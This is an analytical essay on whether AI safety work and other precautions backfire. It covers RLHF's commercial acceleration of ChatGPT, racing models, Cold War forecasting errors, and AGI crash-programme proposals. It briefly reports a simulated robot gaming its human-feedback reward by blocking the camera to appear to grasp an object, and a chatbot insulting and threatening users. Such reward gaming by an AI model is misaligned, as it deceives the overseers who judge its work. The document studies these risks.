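Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful, and a system that does what its users want is easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers developed it, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF probably brought the chatbot boom forward by some weeks. Another worry is that better safety encourages companies to take bigger risks. This can happen in theory, but it raises the total risk only under fairly special conditions.

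### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict text is an awkward assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers usually start by training it on good answers that people have written, which is called supervised learning. RLHF then adds three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best.
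2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. In the usual method, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalize it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise find strange answers that score well but that nobody would like.

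People therefore don't have to define what they want, as long as they can recognize it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. The project also showed a weakness of the method. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

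Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, explains why he did this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He expected people to control advanced AI by judging its actions, and most researchers he talked to thought this would take too much expensive human labour. He wanted to get the simple version working, then move on to methods, such as debate between AI systems, in which AI helps people judge work they can't check alone.

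The simple version was commercially valuable. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. RLHF also helps companies discourage the kind of embarrassing answers that Google had feared from its own chatbot.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano published his defence on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because supervised learning worked nearly as well. He added that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

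Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

Christiano asked how large the total was, and Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano replied that he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that it would speed up AGI by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The table shows what $10 billion of extra spending in one year would do if progress kept pace with spending.

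| Total investment that year | Share added by $10 billion | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 5.2 weeks |
| $200 billion | 5% | 2.6 weeks |
| $500 billion | 2% | 1 week |
| $600 billion | 1.7% | 0.9 weeks |

Christiano's guess for a single year was lower because he expected diminishing returns. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and that the race might have much larger effects.

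Habryka's total for 2023 was probably too high. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent about $150 billion that year on capital projects of every kind, including Amazon's warehouses. If AI investment was closer to $100 billion, the $10 billion that ChatGPT added was about a tenth of it. By early 2026, the same four companies planned to spend more than $600 billion in a year, mostly on data centres and chips for AI, which is about $10 billion every six days.

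The four companies' spending roughly quadrupled in three years, which also makes $10 billion look too low as an estimate of the spending ChatGPT set off. If, without ChatGPT, the boom had started with GPT-4 three and a half months later and then followed the same course, their spending in 2026 would have been about $75 billion lower. Progress would have been delayed by less than three and a half months, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and much research didn't depend on the boom. For ChatGPT as a whole, an acceleration of several weeks is therefore more plausible than one or two, and Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks is about the maximum under these assumptions.

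How much of those weeks can be attributed to RLHF depends on how well ChatGPT would have done without it. Christiano thought the free, convenient chat window mattered more, and that people were noticing several years of progress all at once. He had seen comparisons in which OpenAI's first RLHF version of GPT-3.5 was only modestly better than the supervised version before it. Habryka pointed to the chatbot Microsoft released in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that older models without RLHF had behaved better, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly.

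Other companies would have found RLHF before long. DeepMind described a chatbot trained with it in September 2022, though DeepMind had helped develop the method and its researchers shared some of the safety motives behind it.

One commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. His team worked on RLHF before it was worth much commercially, so safety researchers got early practice while companies gained little. This answer is good but incomplete, because he also admitted that the more ambitious methods he hoped to test needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. The head start therefore led to less safety research than he had planned, which he called the most compelling argument against the work's value.

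### When better safety raises the risk

RLHF made AI more attractive to buyers. Better safety can also change how much risk a developer chooses to take, as a toy model with invented numbers illustrates.

A developer picks a speed *s* and gains *s* from it. The chance of a disaster is 0.05*s*²/*k*, where *k* is the developer's skill at safety, and the developer loses 10 if a disaster happens. The developer's expected net gain is therefore *s* − 0.5*s*²/*k*. The gain rises by 1 per unit of speed and the expected loss rises by *s*/*k*, so the best choice is *s* = *k*. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each disaster also causes other people a loss of 30.

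| Safety skill | Speed | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain | Others' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (best choice) | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 (held fixed) | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 (best choice) | 10% | 1 | 3 |

Doubling the developer's skill would halve the risk if its speed stayed the same, but the developer goes twice as fast and the risk doubles.

If the developer bore the whole loss, this would be a sensible choice, like driving faster on a better road. It is a problem when others bear part of the loss, because the developer ignores their share when it picks a speed. Here their expected loss doubles and outweighs everything the developer gains. A developer that bore everyone's losses would choose a speed of only 0.5 at the higher skill, with a 0.6 percent chance of disaster.

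The result depends on how strongly the developer responds. If skill doubles, total risk rises only if speed increases by more than about 41 percent. In the toy model, each unit of speed is worth as much as the last, so the developer speeds up a lot. If the gain were the natural logarithm of *s* instead, the best speed would be the square root of *k*, and the risk would stay at 5 percent however good safety became. If a shortage of chips kept the developer from speeding up, better safety would reduce the risk.

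### Models of competition

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) model competition between companies, assuming that a company can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but companies may use the improvement to compete harder, which can cancel the safety benefit completely.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an important exception. Companies that care little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as they practically can, so they don't respond to a safety breakthrough by pushing further, and it always lowers the risk. Small safety improvements are most likely to be wasted on companies that are already somewhat careful and have been holding back. Total risk can rise in Modeling Cooperation's model, but only if the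 breakthrough helps equally at all levels of performance and the winner emerges in a particular way, which Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The toy model makes the first of these assumptions, so its doubling of the risk shows what can happen more than what is likely to happen.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model, in which *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI can cut corners on safety. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

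If none of the *n* teams knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If every team knows everyone's skill, these figures rise to 67 and 83 percent, because a leader who knows a rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include better safety technology, but their model suggests which kind would help. When *μ* is higher, skill matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners. Raising *μ* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the risk from 50 to 25 percent for two teams without information. Research that makes careful methods almost as fast as careless ones should have a similar effect. RLHF partly fits this description, because a company that leaves it out gets a worse product.

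*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by keeping level with safety.

Suppose a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own progress and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's, and the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half of top speed, the firms will not pace themselves indefinitely when the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last, and above 1, all-out racing cannot last. If safety advances at three-quarters of top speed instead, these limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At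 a risk of 0.6, faster safety research would therefore rule out a permanent race.

But in the same model, a lower risk makes racing more attractive. If researchers cut the risk of running ahead of safety from 0.6 to 0.4 while safety still advanced at half of top speed, lasting restraint would become impossible. By this reasoning, helping safety catch up does more good than making it a little less dangerous to run ahead. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their newest models from each other. Seeing each other's models helps here because the firms can respond to each other's restraint, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once.

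Neither result applies if companies ignore the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe would hurt every player equally. The loss then cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead, so everyone races no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. In such a race, the main worry about safety research goes away, because companies that ignore the risk will not speed up when it falls.

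### Safety methods that companies want

Recent work, mostly arguments and models, gives more reasons to expect alignment research to speed up AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a company can't make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system to automate research, so alignment problems may hold back progress. If so, solving them would speed up progress just as AI was becoming able to improve itself. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* promotes alignment research to policymakers and investors as probably a competitive advantage.

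Some safety methods add little to what a model can do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding artificial text to a model's training data to give the model better tendencies from the start, and finds only a marginal effect on general abilities. The paper also notes that companies are more likely to adopt simple methods that reduce performance only slightly.

Safety methods that slow development can backfire in a different way. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down and let reckless ones take the lead. The weakest premise, as the post concedes, is that safeguards slow a company much. RLHF, a clear exception, spread because it made products better.

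*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques for making AI controllable could also help malicious people control it. How much they would help is an empirical question, and the paper recommends that alignment researchers assess this risk whenever they publish a technique.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose results are not closely tied to general capability. It relies on a measure introduced in 2024 by Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety tests mostly reward models for being more capable. Such a screen could catch ordinary capability research labeled as safety work, but it might well have let RLHF through. RLHF made GPT-4 much easier to sell but hardly changed its exam scores. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model averaged 73.7 percent on a set of exams before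 RLHF and 74.0 percent after it.

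## How common self-defeating precautions are

The episodes described so far cannot show how often precautions backfire, since people study them because they went wrong or seemed to. Precautions probably backfire much less often than these stories suggest. Attempts to build a feared technology before someone else does are the likely exception.

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield mentioned that governments sometimes underestimate their rivals, but drew his lessons from two cases in which they overestimated them. The philosopher Stefan Schubert commented that he thought it would be better to survey all the relevant cases and look for the overall pattern. Belfield agreed that the essay would be inadequate as evidence of a pattern, and that critics could accuse him of choosing cases by their outcome. He had wanted to give readers a cautionary tale to remember when somebody next proposed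 a sprint. He said he would like someone to check whether mistaken sprints or mistaken failures to sprint are more common.

### What people remember

Suppose governments take 900 precautions, of which 100 backfire and 800 quietly succeed. If historians remember 80 percent of the backfires and 10 percent of the successes, they remember 80 of each. Backfires then make up half of the remembered cases but only about 11 percent of all 900 precautions.

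The estimated rate of self-defeating precautions depends heavily on how many successes historians forget. If they remembered 40 percent of successes, an even split between successes and self-defeating precautions among the remembered cases would mean a true rate of 33 percent. If they remembered only 1 percent of successes, the true rate would be about 1 percent.

Government officials also judge from memory. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* complains that senior readers tend to judge all intelligence estimates by the two or three that make a strong impression on them.

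People can also overlook backfires. Another commenter on Belfield's essay mentioned Japan's germ warfare programme, which killed many people in China before and during the Second World War. The programme supposedly began because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ weapons and the need to ban them, and the Japanese assumed that Western countries already had such weapons. If so, this backfire was worse than most of the famous ones.

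### Precautions that worked

In 1967 the WHO began an intensive campaign against smallpox, which then infected more than 10 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But the campaign created one new weakness, because countries stopped vaccinating and people lost their immunity. Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who defected in 1992, said that Soviet leaders saw this as a military opportunity and kept producing the virus. Nobody is known to have used it, and the campaign has saved tens of millions of lives.

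The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phasing out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Countries have since eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty covers, and UN scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Some opponents predicted that food would spoil for lack of refrigerants, but that did not happen. Many of the replacement chemicals warm the climate, but less than CFCs do, so the treaty also slowed global warming.

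The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record, but how much credit it deserves is less clear. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 10 to 20 new nuclear states by 1975. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* counts only two, Israel and India, and China brings the total to three. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) surveyed sixty years of forecasts and found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. However, Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that the early treaty lacked effective verification, and that France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Sokolski (2021) notes that the number of nuclear-armed states outside the treaty has grown from zero in 1970 to four, though Israel probably had a bomb by 1970. Three of the four never joined, so the treaty did not lead them to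 acquire weapons, although it also failed to restrain them.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, four of the new countries had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory. An American programme sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar paid to secure warheads, destroy missiles and give weapons scientists other work. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. Critics in Congress warned that the aid would free Russian money for new weapons, but Russia's arsenal kept shrinking. A more serious objection is that nuclear weapons might have protected Ukraine from invasion. If so, removing them did terrible harm, but the programme was meant to prevent a different danger, that weapons would be stolen or scattered.

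These four cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, because they are well known for having succeeded. But they show that predictions of backfire are often wrong.

### Whether people overestimate their rivals

If governments usually overestimate their rivals' progress, mistaken races should be common. American forecasts of Soviet forces were often badly wrong, but in both directions. Most of the figures below come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

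| What Americans forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb (1948) | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Heavy bombers (1955–57) | 700–800 | No more than 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| Medium bombers (1954–57) | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| ICBMs (1957) | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| Launchers for shorter-range missiles (1960) | 250 by mid-1961, then no more | 709 by 1964 |

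In the 1950s American analysts overestimated the Soviet bombers and missiles that could reach the United States and underestimated those aimed at Europe and Asia. They assumed that Soviet planners shared American priorities. Garthoff adds that analysts favoured the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more military preparation than necessary.

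The most striking underestimate is the CIA's forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that five days before the Soviets tested a bomb, the CIA repeated its forecast that they would have one in mid-1953. Its analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had little good uranium. But an informant at an East German chemical works reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough calcium to help make 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted the surveys instead. They also gave too little weight to the Soviets' advantage in knowing that a bomb would work.

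In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a former RAND strategist, challenged the idea that Americans always exaggerated the Soviet threat. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009) reprints a fuller version of his argument from 1976. Wohlstetter collected the 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice. In 42 cases the Soviets ended up with more than the top of the range.

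Wohlstetter wanted to discredit the theory that American exaggeration drove the arms race, but he counted a whole set of forecasts instead of choosing examples. An article in The New York Review of Books replied that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the government's worst case. That is plainly wrong for these forecasts. But the forecasts covered only long-range offensive weapons and were made when officials were embarrassed about the missile gap and anxious not to repeat it. Yusuf reports that in the late 1960s American analysts expected as many as 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers. The Soviets deployed about 100, although by then a treaty limited them.

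Later American forecasts were again too high. Yusuf reports that between 1974 and 1986 at least 10 of 17 new Soviet strategic weapons arrived later than predicted. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some projections put the number of Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, more than twice the actual number.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for the politics site Good Authority, describes a systematic study of how well Western intelligence agencies tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right more than 90 percent of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. This is compatible with Yusuf's account, because judging a programme's progress is different from predicting which countries will decide to start one. Bollfrass also found that estimates tended to be more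 accurate where inspections were stricter, so losing access to Iran's plants probably makes mistakes about Iran more likely.

The wording of a question may also affect officials' probability estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. For one pair of questions, officials estimated the chance that one militant group had killed more civilians than another, and the chance of the reverse. The average answers added up to more than 100 percent, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). An official may therefore give too high a probability when asked whether a rival has given up building a weapon, and also when asked whether it is building one, which frightened governments are more likely to ask.

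Strength does not necessarily calm these fears. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, and that members of the Russian elite who thought Russia was rising were more likely to feel threatened by NATO. The missile gap period fits this finding, since the United States had far more bombers than the Soviets and still feared a surprise attack.

An overestimate does more harm if the rival responds to the build-up it causes. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, argue that the Soviets mostly followed their own plans. They quote the defence secretary Harold Brown's remark that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build", and cite a 1995 Pentagon study which found that the needs of Soviet arms factories were the main reason for the growing numbers of weapons. According to History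 News Network, the same study, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, also found that American analysts tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. The 2021 paper relies heavily on interviews with former American officials. Its history begins in the late 1960s, so it cannot show how the Soviets reacted to the missile build-up of 1961.

Governments misjudge their rivals often enough that racing them on the basis of an early estimate is risky. But governments do not consistently overestimate their rivals, so not racing can also be a mistake.

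### Scoring the cases

A case is "clear" here if the evidence supports all four conditions for acceleration, including that the danger would otherwise have come later or not at all. It is "disputed" if serious evidence points both ways on at least one condition, and "weak" if at least one condition is probably not met.

| Precaution | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's letter | Weak | It led to little research and saved a few months at most |
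| Szilard's secrecy campaign | Weak | It probably slowed Germany, if it had any effect |
| British and American bomb programme | Clear | Fear of a German bomb produced the first bombs years early |
| Missile-gap build-up | Disputed | The American arsenal grew sooner, but its effect on the risk of war is uncertain |
| Gilpatric's speech | Weak | Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had |
| Soviet biological weapons expansion | Weak | There is little evidence that its leaders acted from fear |
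| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons | Weak | The Soviets had strong reasons of their own to expand |
| Atoms for Peace | Disputed | It helped India but also created inspections |
| Osirak raid | Disputed | It started a secret programme but removed a reactor |
| Strikes on Iran | Disputed | They destroyed machinery but ended most inspections |
| Asilomar rules | Weak | The feared accidents never happened |
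| AI principles and pause letter | Weak | Nobody has shown that either one sped up AI |
| Warning about mirror bacteria | Weak | Nobody is known to have moved closer to making one |
| Flu vaccine work before 1977 | Disputed | It is the likeliest source of the epidemic, but no trial records are public |
| Public warnings about bioterrorism | Disputed | They influenced al-Qaeda, which already wanted such weapons |
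| Anthrax defence research | Disputed | It probably supplied the bacteria, but the case against Ivins is unproven |
| Bird flu experiments | Disputed | They created the feared virus but caused no known outbreak |
| Founding of DeepMind | Weak | Scientific ambition mattered more than fear |
| Founding of OpenAI | Clear | The founders feared advanced AI, and ChatGPT set off a rush to build it |
| Founding of Anthropic | Disputed | Nobody knows how much it hurried its rivals |
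| RLHF | Disputed | It probably sped up the chatbot boom, but perhaps only by days |
| Car safety rules | Weak | Some drivers took more risks, but total harm probably did not rise |

Even the two clear cases count as self-defeating only under some definitions of the danger. The Allied programme brought the danger closer if Allied leaders feared atomic weapons in general, as Szilard had since 1933, but not if they feared only a German nuclear monopoly. OpenAI made it less likely that Google alone would control AI, but it also brought powerful AI closer before anyone had worked out how to control it.

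### A rough range

Two of these 22 precautions (9 percent) clearly backfired. If all the disputed ones did too, the share is 55 percent. Both figures are too high for precautions in general, because critics had accused almost all of these of backfiring. If people remember 80 percent of backfires and 10 percent of other precautions, as in the illustration, the range falls to about 1 to 13 percent. Those memory rates are invented, so this range is only a rough guide.

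The risk also differs by type of precaution:

- **Public health measures and safety rules:** probably no more than a few percent. Researchers have studied many of them, and they rarely find that people's riskier behaviour outweighs the protection.
- **Restraint and secrecy:** probably low. Szilard's secrecy campaign, Nixon's renunciation, Asilomar, the AI appeals and the mirror bacteria warning all score "weak". Five cases are too few to establish a low rate, but critics had suspected most of them of backfiring, so they were a fairly hard test.
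- **Reactor exports and attacks on nuclear sites:** unknown. Statistical studies exist, but they disagree or have too few cases.
- **Building the feared thing first:** perhaps a third to most. The table has six examples: the atomic bomb, the missile build-up, the bird flu viruses and the three AI companies. Two are clear and three disputed.

Selective memory matters less for this last group, because crash programmes are expensive and hard to forget, though some may still be missing. The United States developed the hydrogen bomb partly from fear of a Soviet one, and the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the Americans, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Because the Soviet programme was real, the American effort probably brought such weapons forward by a few years at most.

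A better estimate would require a list of precautions chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could include every American weapons programme since 1945 that officials justified by a rival's progress, every WHO disease campaign and every arms control treaty. For each one, they would record the feared harm, the forecasts made at the time and the evidence later found in archives. They should also include precautions that governments considered and rejected, as Fuhrmann and Kreps did for attacks on nuclear sites, because those cases show what can happen when nobody acts.

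With 200 cases, a measured rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the researchers would still have to agree on what would have happened without each precaution, and that is what people most often dispute about the cases in the table.

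## Warning signs that could be seen beforehand

The best warning sign that a precaution may backfire is that it consists of building the feared thing. When it does, two further warning signs are that the builders have not verified what they believe about a rival and that nobody outside the project can stop it.

### Testing seven signs

The table lists seven possible warning signs. For each, it gives a backfire that showed the sign beforehand, one that didn't, and a false alarm, meaning a precaution that showed the sign but did little or no harm. Several of the backfires are disputed.

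| Sign | Caught | Missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds the feared thing | Allied atomic bomb | Public warnings about bioterrorism | Ordinary vaccine research, which has to grow dangerous microbes |
| It rests on an unverified belief about a rival | Missile build-up | Flu vaccine work before 1977, which involved no rival | Szilard's secrecy campaign |
| Nothing would make it stop | Allied atomic bomb, which continued after the Alsos findings | ChatGPT, which came out while OpenAI's charter still promised to stop competing in some circumstances | Car safety rules, which have no end date |
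| It shows others that the thing is possible or wanted | Public warnings about bioterrorism | Osirak raid | Warning about mirror bacteria |
| It adds a capable competitor | Founding of OpenAI | Missile build-up, since the United States was already competing | Perhaps Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had a safe product |
| Secrecy keeps doubts from being heard | Missile build-up, since RAND never saw the lower estimates | Bird flu experiments, which scientists argued about in public | Screening of American fission papers in 1940 |
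| The people who run it gain as the danger grows | Anthrax research, if the FBI was right about Ivins's motive | Allied atomic bomb, since the refugees who pressed for it mostly wanted to stop Hitler | Vaccine makers, who earn more when a disease spreads |

These signs come from the same cases that test them, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

One warning sign is that the precaution creates or revives something dangerous that is not already loose in the world. This applies to the atomic bomb, OpenAI, the bird flu experiments and the 1977 flu virus, which had vanished from people twenty years earlier. The broader sign, building the feared thing, is less useful because it would also include most vaccine research. Laboratories all over the world grow microbes that already infect people, and an escape usually adds little to the danger. Adding a capable competitor to an industry is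 mostly the same warning sign, so it doesn't need a separate entry.

An unverified belief about a rival is a warning sign only when acting on it requires major sacrifices or is hard to undo. Szilard had no proof that Germany wanted a bomb when he asked physicists to keep their work secret, but secrecy only delayed the credit they received. A government that demanded proof before every minor precaution would take too few precautions.

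One warning sign is that nobody outside a project can end it. NIH, for example, could end projects by withholding grants. A project's own promise to stop is not enough, because the project can drop it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in writing to stop in certain circumstances, and both later dropped those promises.

The other three signs are too common to be useful as warnings. People who warn the public almost always tell somebody that a danger is possible, almost all military work is secret, and almost everyone who works on a danger gets more money when that danger grows. Dismissing people because of their interests can also be a mistake, as it was when the CIA distrusted the Army's and Navy's missile estimates.

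Even the remaining warning signs are not enough to determine whether a rival is really racing. All of them would have applied to the American hydrogen bomb program, although the Soviets really were building a hydrogen bomb. They do help identify cases that merit further investigation.

### When the most optimistic group decides

Something dangerous is more likely to be built when many groups could each build it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, if any one of several groups can go ahead with a project, the group with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides for everyone. This "unilateralist's curse" can arise even if every group means well and none is biased.

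Suppose a project's true value is −1, so nobody should do it. Each group's estimate of that value has a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, so each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead.

| Groups that can act alone | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Chance that a majority would vote to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
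| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

Groups that can't hold a vote can protect themselves by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if projects are as likely to be good as bad, four groups should each go ahead only when they estimate a project's value at above about 1. This cuts the chance that any of them goes ahead from 50 percent to 9 percent.

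The model best fits decisions to publish. In the late 1970s, only about four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was undemocratic.

The model fits the AI companies less well because it assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, and the companies' founders believed that it did. It also assumes that each group makes its own mistakes. A vote won't help if everyone relies on the same wrong estimate, as RAND's analysts did in the late 1950s.

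*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not show unilateral action to be mostly harmful. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same difficulty, citing Ellsberg, who leaked the secret history of the Vietnam War although most people with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. The historical objection is a good reason not to apply their principle to every dissident, but it is weaker for irreversible technologies, where one mistake can do enormous harm.

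### Checks before acting

A government that fears a rival is racing to develop a technology should fund an investigation before it spends money to compete. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield suggests watching whether the rival's leading researchers stop publishing, where it keeps its computing power, and how much its government spends. Scientific journals gave Flerov good evidence about the Allied atomic bomb project and Peierls good evidence about the German one.

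Before starting a programme, the government should also write exit conditions that state what evidence would end it, who will judge that evidence and when. The best time for a review is just before spending jumps. The Manhattan Project reached that point in the autumn of 1942, two years before the Alsos findings. Funding should lapse unless somebody outside the programme renews it, so that stopping doesn't depend on an insider having the courage to object.

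Insiders rarely stop a programme by leaving it. Several leading physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb, but Belfield says they kept working on it after the government overruled them. Ellsberg thought the only person who left in protest was his own father, a factory designer, who kept his reason secret.

The government should pay outsiders to argue that the precaution will backfire. They should ask who would copy it, how a rival would respond, and what happens if the fear behind it is wrong. They need to see the secret estimates, including dissenting ones, and their budgets should not depend on what they conclude. Fierce argument among insiders, which RAND had plenty of, does not replace this outside review.

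The main objection to these checks is that they take time, which may be disastrous if the threat is real. In the invented example of a government deciding whether to sprint, there was an even chance that a rival programme existed, a rival monopoly would do 100 units of harm, and checking first reduced expected harm by 10 units. If the delay gives a real rival a 5 percent chance of winning, it adds 0.5 × 0.05 × 100, or 2.5 units, so checking is still worthwhile. At 20 percent, the delay adds 10 units and cancels the benefit. The benefit is also smaller if the check sometimes gives the wrong answer.

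Governments can often reduce the delay caused by investigating a threat if they continue cheap research in the meantime. Science was a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost, so the Allies could have reviewed the evidence on Germany's bomb program without stopping the physicists' work.

### A crash programme for advanced AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted to approve. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts. The defence secretary would give the work a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. The recommendation contains no budget and no condition for stopping.

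So far the government has adopted the language of a Manhattan Project for AI more than the plan. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). The White House has also linked its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, to the original project. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it is a task force, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers and religious organizations as well as AI companies.

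The government has also allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. The commission's priorities may have shifted too. In August 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which cited Reuters.

The evidence on China is mixed. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the 2024 report as saying that the two countries are "neck and neck" in important technologies. That describes China's capabilities, not whether it is sprinting to AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and add that China does not publicly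 talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

A state's public behaviour is weak evidence of what it is doing in secret, since the Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme for almost twenty years. China's AI effort is certainly serious. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models that anyone can download perform close to the best, and that state policy and money support their spread. But it found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. These findings fit an ambitious commercial strategy at least as well as a secret crash programme.

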